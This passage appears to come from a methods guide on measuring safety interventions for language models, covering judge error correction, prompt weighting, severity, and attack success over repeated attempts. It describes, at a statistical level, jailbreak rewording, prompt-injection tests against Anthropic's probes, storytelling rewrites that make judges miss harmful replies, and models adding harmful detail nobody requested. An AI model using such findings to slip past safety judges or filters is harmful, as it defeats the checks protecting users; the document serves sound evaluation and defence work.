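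A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags as harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. If the true harm rate is p, the responses it flags are a mixture of real harm and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

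Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the observed rate is 3% + 0.87 × p. In the constructed example, this judge would produce the following results (true values in brackets):

| Category | Observed p0 | Observed p1 | ΔP | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
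|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 6.5% (4%) | 3.9% (1%) | −2.6 points (−3) | 40% (75%) | 0.58 (0.24) |
| B: hate | 20.4% (20%) | 11.7% (10%) | −8.7 points (−10) | 43% (50%) | 0.52 (0.44) |
| C: adversarially worded requests | 72.6% (80%) | 55.2% (60%) | −17.4 points (−20) | 24% (25%) | 0.47 (0.375) |

Subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the 3% of false alarms, so every difference is multiplied by 0.87 and the categories keep their order. The relative reduction is still distorted because its denominator, the observed baseline, includes the false alarms. They make up almost half of that baseline in A but only 4% in C, so the relative reduction looks much smaller than it is in A and almost unchanged in C. When the effect is measured by odds ratio, A goes from the largest effect to the smallest.

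A constant error rate can therefore make the relative reduction appear to depend on the baseline. Suppose a filter prevented half of the harm in all three categories. With this judge, it would seem to prevent 27% in A, 43% in B and 48% in C. An evaluator might conclude that the filter works best where harm is common, and that its relative reduction can't be applied to new categories.

False alarms cause all of this distortion in the relative reduction. If the judge missed 10% of harmful responses but raised no false alarms, both observed rates would be 90% of their true values, so their ratio would be correct. Missed refusals distort the generative power that measures added refusals, but false alarms don't.

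The Microsoft corpus shows how much a judge with fairly high specificity can overstate the rate of rare harm. People had labeled each of the 1,250 responses in four categories, and 146 of the 5,000 labels were harmful. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the same responses, it wrongly flagged 233 harmless cases and missed 76 harmful ones. Its specificity was 95%, yet more than three quarters of its flags were wrong, and the observed harm rate was 6.1% instead of 2.9%. Many of the errors involved educational explanations, or harmless text containing words that often appear in harmful text.

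### Correcting the rates with human labels

If evaluators know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 article on screening tests. In category A, it turns the observed baseline of 6.48% back into (6.48 − 3)/0.87 = 4%. To estimate the two error rates, evaluators have people label some responses that the judge has also labeled. For the relative reduction they need only the specificity, because the rest of the denominator cancels:

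relative reduction = (observed p0 − observed p1) / (observed p0 − (1 − specificity))

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average error without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people label 200 responses chosen at random from 1,000 and find 21 harmful. The judge flagged 25 of the same 200, so it overstated the rate by two percentage points. If it flagged 12% of the other 800, the corrected rate is 10%. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get, and gives them almost none if they are uninformative.

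Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. But PPI needs the labeled responses to be a random sample of those in the test. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it remains valid when the share of harmful responses differs between the labeled set and the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Evaluators can then choose how many harmful and harmless responses people label, and Lee and colleagues give a method for choosing the split that produces the narrowest interval.

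### Why correction is hard when harm is rare

These standard errors, in percentage points, come from the formulas in Chen and colleagues. They assume the same judge as before, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and 800 other responses that only the judge has labeled:

| Method | A with the intervention (true rate 1%) | C with the intervention (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.7 | 3.5 |
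| Rogan–Gladen | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| PPI | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.6 | 2.2 |

In C, every correction beats using the human labels alone. In A, the Rogan–Gladen estimator and ordinary PPI are worse than ignoring the judge completely, and PPI++ barely improves on the human labels. (The formulas are only rough here, since the 200 labeled responses would include about two harmful ones.)

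The judge's false alarms outnumber the harmful responses, so a small error in estimating the false alarm rate has a large effect. With 200 human labels, the estimated specificity could easily be off by a percentage point. If the evaluator estimated it at 98% instead of 97%, the corrected relative reduction in A would be 58% instead of 75%. An estimate of 96% would give a reduction of 105%, which is impossible. In C, the same errors would leave the result at about 25%. People would have to label about 7,000 harmless responses to reduce the standard error of the specificity to 0.2 points.

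Having people check only the responses that the judge flags would take much less work. In A, that means about 65 responses without the intervention and 39 with it. On average, people would confirm 36 and 9 of them as harmful, which gives the correct relative reduction of 75%. The judge would still miss a tenth of the harmful responses in each condition, but this doesn't change the relative reduction if its sensitivity is the same in both.

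Human labels also have to come from responses like the ones in the test. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the judge had a false-alarm rate of 37.9% on a human-labeled set, but only 11% of responses counted as unsafe before the attack. With those figures, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative harm rate. The labeled set probably contained more borderline responses, so the error rates measured on it can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

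### Two tools for checking a judge

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free program that applies PPI to small evaluations. The user supplies the judge's scores and human scores for a random sample of the outputs, and the program corrects the averages, confidence intervals and significance tests. To check the corrected tests, Arawjo simulated about 3.7 million comparisons between conditions with no real difference, using judges with various kinds of bias and noise. The corrected tests found a false difference about 5% of the time, as intended, while the rate for tests on the judge's raw scores was often much higher.

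Good agreement between a judge and people doesn't prevent false findings. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In one simulation with yes-or-no labels, a judge with a κ of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

Arawjo found the same problem in real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored the topics about equally (p = 0.47). The average score from six language models agreed reasonably well with theirs (κ = 0.66), but the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated the essays on one topic. With 30 human scores per topic, the corrected test showed a significant difference in only 5% of 300 random draws of those scores.

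Arawjo recommends at least 15 human labels per condition, and preferably 30. A judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. In a safety test, the same judge can meet the 0.4 threshold in one category and miss it in another. For example, when the intervention is applied, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity has a squared correlation of 0.73 in category C but only 0.20 in category A.

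Thirty labels are also too few for A. There is a 39% chance that people would agree with the judge on all 30. The correction would then change nothing, and the evaluator would report a harm rate of about 3.9% instead of 1%. Arawjo acknowledges that evalstats treats perfect agreement as proof of a perfect judge and suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction.

The UK AI Security Institute has proposed using regression to study judges. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models human and automated scores in one equation, with a term for who gave each score. In its first example, a researcher and an automated judge each score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10, and the regression shows that the judge is stricter. Other terms can test whether a judge prefers long answers or disagrees with people only on certain questions. An interaction term between the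 judge and the model that wrote the answer can show whether the judge favors its own output. *LLM judges on trial*, the Institute's shorter introduction to the framework, mentions evidence that judges give higher grades to models from their own family. The examples in *Skewed Score* all use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how biased real judges are.

Evaluators could add an interaction between the judge and the intervention to test whether human labels and the judge's labels give different effects. But on the log-odds scale, this interaction can appear even when the judge is equally accurate with and without the intervention. In category A, the judge's error rates were the same in both conditions, yet the odds ratio is 0.24 with correct labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels. Evaluators should therefore also compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity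 between the two conditions.

### When the intervention changes the judge's errors

Many interventions change how a model writes. A system prompt might make it add warnings or explain the risks at length, which may make its answers harder for a judge to classify. Suppose an intervention adds a warning to every answer in category B but leaves the harmful content in place. The true harm rate stays at 20%, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% because the warnings make some harmful answers look safe. The observed rate then falls from 20.4% to 16.4%, so the intervention seems to have prevented about a fifth of the harm.

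The opposite error can hide a real benefit. Suppose the intervention in category A replaces short refusals with long safety explanations, and the judge's specificity falls from 97% to 92%. The true harm rate falls from 4% to 1%, but the observed rate rises from 6.5% to 8.8%. Switching between the difference, the relative reduction and the odds ratio can't fix this, because all three are calculated from the same wrong rates.

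Style alone can change a judge's errors. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses as bullet points, news reports or stories while keeping their meaning. The changes had almost no effect on human judgments, but the storytelling style made several automated judges more likely to label harmful responses as safe. Bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) cites increases of up to 24 percentage points in the share of harmful responses that judges miss after small changes in style.

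Arawjo constructed an example in which a new system prompt makes feedback shorter and better, but the judge gives longer answers higher scores. On 60 simulated items scored out of 25, the judge's raw scores changed by −0.08 points. With 15 human scores per condition, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5. The correction worked without anyone knowing that length was the problem, because people had scored the same random items in both conditions.

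Using human labels from only one condition can make the error worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

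These were tests of knowledge, but the same thing could happen if an evaluator measures a judge's errors on the original model and uses them to correct the results for the safeguarded model. Fiedler shows that the resulting error grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 approaches zero. He recommends reporting this quantity for each model, and the difference between models with its confidence interval.

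A judge's errors can also differ between prompt categories. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge then labeled responses from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions. Across all the models, the rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, but no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which version was most accurate. Still, an evaluator who compares an intervention's effect on copyright with its effect on other categories may partly be measuring the wording of the judge's instructions.

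### How severe is the harm that remains?

A judge with only two labels treats a vague hint and a full set of dangerous instructions as equally harmful. An intervention that reduces full instructions to vague hints has reduced harm even if the harm rate stays the same. Evaluators can measure this by using a severity scale and calculating p0 and p1 at each level, for example as the share of responses with at least moderate harm.

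*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI training method designed partly to make failures less severe. Refusal training teaches a model to answer or refuse according to what the user seems to want. In safe-completion training, the reward is instead the product of the response's safety and helpfulness scores, both between zero and one. A dangerous answer gets a low reward however helpful it is, but the model can get a good reward by giving general information or suggesting a safe alternative.

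The researchers trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. They also compared OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, though these models differed in many other ways. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, an automated judge labeled each response safe or unsafe. Another judge graded severity as negligible, low, moderate or high, considering how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both comparisons, unsafe responses were less severe with safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses had moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

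These percentages leave out safe responses, so they can be misleading measures of an effect. Suppose that in category B, 160 of the 200 harmful responses are mild and 40 are severe, and a filter stops 100 of the mild ones. The severe share of harmful responses doubles from 20% to 40%, although the filter made nothing worse. The severe share of all responses stays at 4%. Yuan and colleagues also report severity across all responses, which avoids this problem.

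Safe-completion training changes the style of answers, so it could also change the automated judges' errors. A separate human evaluation provides a check. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five people compared the responses without knowing which model wrote each one. In the controlled pair, the share of unsafe responses fell by about a quarter, from 13% to 10%, while the share with the worst rating fell by a third. The yes-or-no measure therefore did not capture some of the improvement.

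Correcting for the judge's mistakes is even harder at the top of a severity scale. In the Microsoft corpus, people gave the highest severity rating to only seven of 1,250 responses. If a judge wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the others, it would add about 12 false cases to the seven real ones.

### Less harmful than the prompt

In Hu and colleagues' study, people rated the severity of each prompt and its response separately on the same four-level scale, from safe to high. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%.

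Hu and colleagues compared each response with its prompt, not with the answer an unprotected model would have given, so the 61% doesn't measure the effect of a safeguard. A model might answer a hateful question neutrally without any safety training. If 58% of responses were less severe than their prompts without a safeguard and 61% were with one, the safeguard would have raised that share by only three percentage points.

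The 61% also depends on which prompts the annotators wrote. A response can't be less severe than a safe prompt, and 396 of the prompts were safe. Among the other 854, 89% of responses were less severe than the prompt. Most of the "equal" cases were safe prompts with safe answers, so a corpus with more safe prompts would have had a lower overall reduction even if the model had behaved the same way.

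The comparison is more useful for finding where harm comes from. Of the 40 responses that were more severe than their prompts, 32 followed a prompt that people had rated safe. These responses were often more severe because the model added harmful detail that nobody had requested. Most had low severity, but an evaluator who tests an intervention only on harmful prompts would miss them all.

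## Which prompts and how many attempts should count

An overall harm rate is an average over a set of prompts, and evaluators often publish it without saying what those prompts represent. Even if the model stays the same, the rate falls when evaluators add easy prompts and rises when they give the model more chances to fail on each prompt.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem for attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets a model to fulfill. They separate the measured rate from the estimand, the exact quantity it is supposed to estimate. Defining the estimand requires a standard for what counts as a success, a distribution over goals (which harmful requests count and how common each one is), and the test conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can change. The evaluator also needs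 a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal.

If two rates estimate different quantities, a larger sample or a significance test won't make them comparable. Comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The first attack drew 392 responses to each prompt, picked the one that looked most harmful and counted a success if a judge agreed that it was harmful. The second drew one response per prompt. If a prompt produces harm on just 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%, so repetition alone could explain the first attack's higher success rate.

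One experiment tested how much repetition matters by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses tokens. The share of responses that were harmful stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Extra randomness made some prompts less likely to produce a harmful response, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

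In another test, they sent each of 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with highly random sampling and no jailbreak. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model, and the best scored 88%, though with a different judge.

The prompts also have to represent the goals the evaluator has in mind. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten of those 160 requests, all on political activities, against the OpenAI policy the requests were supposed to violate. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. A filter that blocked all ten would get credit for preventing harm that was mostly doubtful.

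### Weighting the categories

When the prompts fall into categories, the distribution over goals includes a weight for each category. If category i makes up a share wᵢ of the prompts and the intervention removes a share rᵢ of its harm, the baseline harm is the sum of wᵢ × p0ᵢ and the harm prevented is the sum of wᵢ × p0ᵢ × rᵢ. Dividing the second by the first gives:

overall relative reduction = Σ hᵢ × rᵢ, where hᵢ = wᵢ × p0ᵢ / Σ (wⱼ × p0ⱼ)

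The correct weight hᵢ is therefore the category's share of baseline harm, not its share of prompts. Here are both shares for the constructed example, with equal numbers of prompts and with the live service's mix:

| Category | Relative reduction | Equal mix: prompts | Equal mix: baseline harm | Live mix: prompts | Live mix: baseline harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 75% | 33% | 4% | 90% | 58% |
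| B: hate | 50% | 33% | 19% | 9% | 29% |
| C: adversarially worded requests | 25% | 33% | 77% | 1% | 13% |
| **Overall reduction** | | | **32%** | | **61%** |

The intervention has the same effect in each category under both mixes. The overall reduction is nearly twice as large under the live mix because most of the harm there comes from A, where the intervention is strongest, while most of the harm in the equal mix comes from C, where it is weakest.

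The plain average of the three reductions, 50%, weights the categories equally. That would be correct only if each category produced a third of the baseline harm, which happens when 80% of the prompts are in A, 16% in B and 4% in C. An evaluator who publishes the plain average is assuming that mix, probably without knowing it.

Since the weights depend on the baselines, the overall reduction can also change when the prompts stay the same. Suppose new safety training lowers the baseline in A from 4% to 1%, and the filter still prevents 75% of the remaining harmful outputs. With the live mix, the filter's overall reduction falls from 61% to 51%, although it works as well as before in every category.

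### When the two conditions have different mixes

So far, both conditions have had the same mix of prompts. If the mixes differ, an intervention that reduces harm in every category can seem to increase it overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

An operator could easily run into this problem by comparing a service's records from before and after a safeguard launches. For example, the mix of prompts might be 90% A, 9% B and 1% C before the launch. Some users then find that the model refuses their requests and reword them, so the mix becomes 80% A, 10% B and 10% C.

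- Before: 0.90 × 4% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 80% = 6.2%
- After: 0.80 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% + 0.10 × 60% = 7.8%

The overall harm rate has risen by a quarter, even though the safeguard lowered it in all three categories. Conversely, if the mix of prompts had shifted the other way and the safeguard had done nothing, the rate would have fallen from 13.2% to 6.2%, and the operator would have credited the safeguard with preventing 53% of the harm.

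The operator can correct for this by using the same weights in both conditions. With the earlier mix, the safeguard lowers the rate from 6.2% to 2.4%. With the later mix, it lowers the rate from 13.2% to 7.8%, a relative reduction of 41%. (The overall odds ratio can mislead even when the mixes are identical, but this reversal can't happen unless they differ.)

If the safeguard itself caused the rewording, though, the rise to 7.8% is a real consequence of launching it. The safeguard's effect on a fixed set of prompts and its effect on what users receive are then different quantities. The operator could estimate the second by giving the safeguard to a random half of users and comparing the two halves.

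### One attempt or a hundred

Evaluators who want to imitate a persistent attacker often count a prompt as harmful if any of several attempts succeeds. Karne used this rule with eight attempts. If each attempt independently has a probability p of producing harm, the probability of at least one harmful reply in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For category A, where p falls from 4% to 1%, the results are:

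| Attempts | Without the intervention | With it | ΔP | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | −3 points | 75% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | −24 points | 71% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 98% | 63% | −35 points | 36% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% | −0.004 points | 0.004% | almost 0 |

Increasing the number of attempts from one to 100 makes the intervention look better by the difference and the odds ratio but worse by the relative reduction. At 1,000 attempts, the intervention looks useless by the relative reduction and nearly perfect by the odds ratio.

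The effect can be described without choosing how many attempts to count. On average, an attacker needs 25 attempts to get a harmful reply without the intervention and 100 with it. This comparison is useful if each attempt costs the attacker money or risks an account ban.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule, counting a request as successfully attacked only if all k attempts succeed. This measures how reliably the attack works. With two attempts in category A, the intervention lowers the rate under this rule from 0.16% to 0.01%, a relative reduction of 94%.

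### Why attempts at one prompt are not independent draws

The table for category A is calculated as if every prompt had the same 4% chance of producing harm, but the model may almost always refuse some prompts and often answer others. Repeated attempts at one prompt therefore measure that prompt's own rate, not the category average.

Here are three ways in which the harm rate for single attempts in A could fall from 4% to 1%:

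| Without the intervention | With it | At least one harmful reply in 100 attempts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt produces harm 4% of the time | Every prompt does so 1% of the time | 98%, then 63% | 36% |
| A tenth of prompts produce harm 40% of the time, the rest never | The same prompts do so 10% of the time | 10%, then 10% | 0% |
| A tenth of prompts produce harm 40% of the time, the rest never | A quarter of those prompts still do so 40% of the time, the rest never | 10%, then 2.5% | 75% |

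In the second case, the intervention makes every vulnerable prompt safer but doesn't stop someone who keeps trying. In the third, it makes most of them completely safe. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from one attempt per prompt or from the overall average over many attempts, and has to look at the rates for individual prompts.

Anthropic published results for one safeguard under both ways of counting. The test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while doing a task. The safeguard, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects that material before the model acts on it. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The relative reductions here are calculated from the published figures:

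| Model | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Relative reduction | Scenarios with a success, without and with probes | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44%, 4.11% | 76% | 38, 26 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03%, 2.09% | 70% | 23, 15 | 35% |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41%, 0.18% | 56% | 8, 4 | 50% |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56%, 0.18% | 68% | 13, 4 | 69% |

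For Opus 4.8, the probes cut successful attempts by about three quarters but protected only about a third of the previously vulnerable scenarios. For Opus 5, the two measures are nearly equal, but they are based on a handful of scenarios.

The attempts clearly did not all have the same, independent chance of success. At a success rate of 7.03%, 200 independent attempts per scenario would almost certainly produce at least one success in all 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 23. For Opus 5 with thinking, the same assumption predicts success in 27 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 13.

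Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread between prompts to predict what many attempts would achieve. They assume that the prompts' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameter α describes how many prompts have rates close to zero. If the success rate after n attempts is known, their prediction for a larger number N is:

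success rate at N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 60% of prompts after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 would halve the share of prompts on which the attack has never succeeded, from 40% to 20%, raising the success rate to 80%.

This is much slower than the decline from repeated attempts on a single prompt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. On any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over prompts shrinks more slowly if enough of them have success rates near zero, because attempts on those prompts keep failing after the easier prompts have produced a success.

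Feng and colleagues tested their formula on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It treated each request's measured success rate as the true rate, so it assumed that a request that failed in all 100 attempts would never succeed.

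They also found that the better of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization did worse than a trained attack, but it was ahead by the 15th. The ranking of two safeguards could reverse in the same way, so an evaluator can't assume that the one with the lower harm rate on single attempts will also have the lower rate over repeated attempts.

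### Estimating very rare harmful replies

Even a tiny probability of harm matters at a large enough scale. If a service gets a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, it will produce one harmful reply a day on average. Tests with a few attempts per prompt would almost never detect such a rate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it takes only one reply per request. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens with normal randomness and had 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. The share rose from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 18% for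 Olmo-3-7B.

A judge's false alarms could account for some of these increases. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often than that, at least with Olmo's style of refusal.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

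estimated harm rate = (1/k) × Σ [P(reply | original model) / P(reply | unsafe model)], summed over the harmful replies among k samples

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In the simplest case, each harmful reply is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, so it counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful reply. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 would be harmful, and the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

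The unsafe version can't differ too much from the original. If it mostly writes replies that the original would almost never produce, a few samples with large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by activation steering, which weakens the internal signal associated with refusal. They can then blend its token probabilities with the original model's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with an automated search on a tenth of the requests.

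The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But Angell and colleagues left requests with no observed harm out of the comparison, and 10,000 samples will contain no harmful reply 37% of the time if the true rate is one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion, and direct sampling on this scale can't confirm them. Both methods also used the same judge, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge's labels were correct.

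The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually don't have for commercial models. For an output filter, a developer could use one set of weighted samples for both conditions. All the harmful replies would count towards p0, and only those that got past the filter would count towards p1.

Angell and colleagues also used their method to measure how much a request's wording affects the harm rate. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was about one in eight million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for one rewrite with the same meaning. An evaluator who repeats one wording thousands of times may therefore learn less about the risk than one who tries a few dozen wordings.

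They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict how dangerous the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so most original requests probably had rewrites in both groups. The result is better evidence about new wordings of familiar requests than about new kinds of request.

### Ordinary use, determined misuse and the worst category

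The right weights and number of attempts depend on which risk the evaluator wants to describe. For the constructed example, three reasonable choices give very different results:

| Risk | Weights | Attempts | Harm rate without and with the intervention | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Live mix | One | 6.2%, 2.4% | 61% |
| Determined misuse | All on C | Three, if independent | 99%, 94% | 6% |
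| Worst category | All on C | One | 80%, 60% | 25% |

For ordinary use, the weights should match real traffic, with each request counted as often as users send it. These weights also make categories easiest to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues note that test authors have no standard way to make prompts equally difficult across categories, so a model might face much harder prompts on hate than on adult content. If the prompts in both categories come from real use, a difference in harm rates at least reflects what users experience.

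Weighting by traffic can hide a small group of dangerous requests. C makes up 1% of live prompts but accounts for a quarter of the harm that remains after the intervention.

A determined attacker who can reword a request will move towards whatever works, so nearly all the weight belongs on the most successful wordings, however rare they are in ordinary traffic. The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts are realistic. Anthropic describes its test with 200 attempts per scenario as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practice on the exact target, and they risk detection each time they try. If an operator bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, a success rate over three attempts may be more realistic than one over 200, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

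Reporting the worst category reveals failures that an average can hide, but "worst" can mean several things. Category C has the highest remaining harm rate and the smallest relative reduction. Category A may still matter most if one harmful reply about weapons could do far more damage than one in C.

Chance also affects which category looks worst. If an evaluator tests 20 categories with 100 prompts each, and the true harm rate with the intervention is 10% in all of them, the highest measured rate will typically be about 16%. Retesting that category on new prompts would show whether it is really worse than the others.

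## Designing the evaluation

Evaluators who choose the measure, categories or weights after seeing the results can pick whichever make the safeguard look best. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends registering the harm categories, the smallest effect worth detecting, the sampling method and the decision rule in advance.

Suppose an operator must decide whether to turn on the intervention from the constructed example in a live service. The estimand is then the change in the share of harmful replies over the live mix of prompts, with one attempt at each prompt and the rest of the system in place. The operator also wants the relative reduction in each category, in case the mix changes. Only 1% of live prompts are in category C, so a test of 3,000 prompts sampled in proportion to traffic would include about 30 from that category. The evaluator therefore tests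 1,000 prompts per category, then weights the results by each category's share of live traffic to estimate the overall change.

The definition of harm should cover every way the system can cause it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a particular page for a harmful task. Mistral-7B's replies were harmful 67.2% of the time, but it fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests and often answered from memory instead. All the replies that followed a fetch were harmful, so an evaluator who counted only those would report a harm rate of 7.8%.

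### A baseline with something to prevent

In *Why Causation Need not Follow From Statistical Association*, Wu and Cheng report an experiment in which people who had not been taught experimental design recognized that nobody can test whether a treatment prevents something that never happens, or whether it causes something that already happens every time.

Evaluators should measure the baseline in a small pilot before running the full test, because software that fills in a table of results won't flag categories with too few harmful replies to show a significant reduction. They can also work out the minimum number they need. McNemar's test treats each changed label like a coin toss, so five changes in the same direction have a two-sided probability of 6.3%, and six have a probability of 3.1%. A category therefore needs at least six harmful replies at baseline to show a significant reduction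 at the 5% level, even with a perfect safeguard.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *EvoSafeHarness*, where they built safety programs for five tool-using models and tested them in three areas of work, with 70 attacks on each combination of model and area. The programs significantly reduced successful attacks in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all but one or two of the 70 attacks even without a safety program.

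In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a simple attack on a protected file that never worked, even without a safeguard. They therefore state that the attack's zero successes with safeguards are not evidence that the safeguards prevented it.

An evaluator whose pilot finds too little harm has several options:

| Change to the test | What the result then describes |
|---|---|
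| Use a version of the model with less safety training | The same prompts, but a different model |
| Use harder prompts, such as jailbreaks | The same model, but users who word requests in that way |
| Keep only prompts that produced harm in the pilot | The same model, but only its known weak points |
| Test more prompts of the same kind | The original model and population, at a higher cost |

Testing the safeguard on a model with less safety training can overstate its effect, because the missing training might have prevented much of the same harm. Testing it on two or three versions of the model with different amounts of safety training would show whether this is happening.

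Such a model can also serve as what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to be capable of the harm. If a test can't get harmful replies from that model, getting none from the finished model is only weak evidence that the finished model is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

Harder prompts can make an uninformative test informative. When Zhang and colleagues compared two conditions on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 100 reworded requests, no attack succeeded in either condition, and they marked the result as saturated. With a different rewording of the same requests, successes fell from 52 in one condition to 28 in the other. But a safeguard may catch one rewording more easily than another, so this result doesn't show how well the safeguard would handle plain requests.

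Evaluators who select prompts that failed in the pilot should measure the baseline again with new attempts, because some of those prompts will have failed only by chance.

### How many responses to collect

With separate samples for the two conditions, the number of independent responses needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

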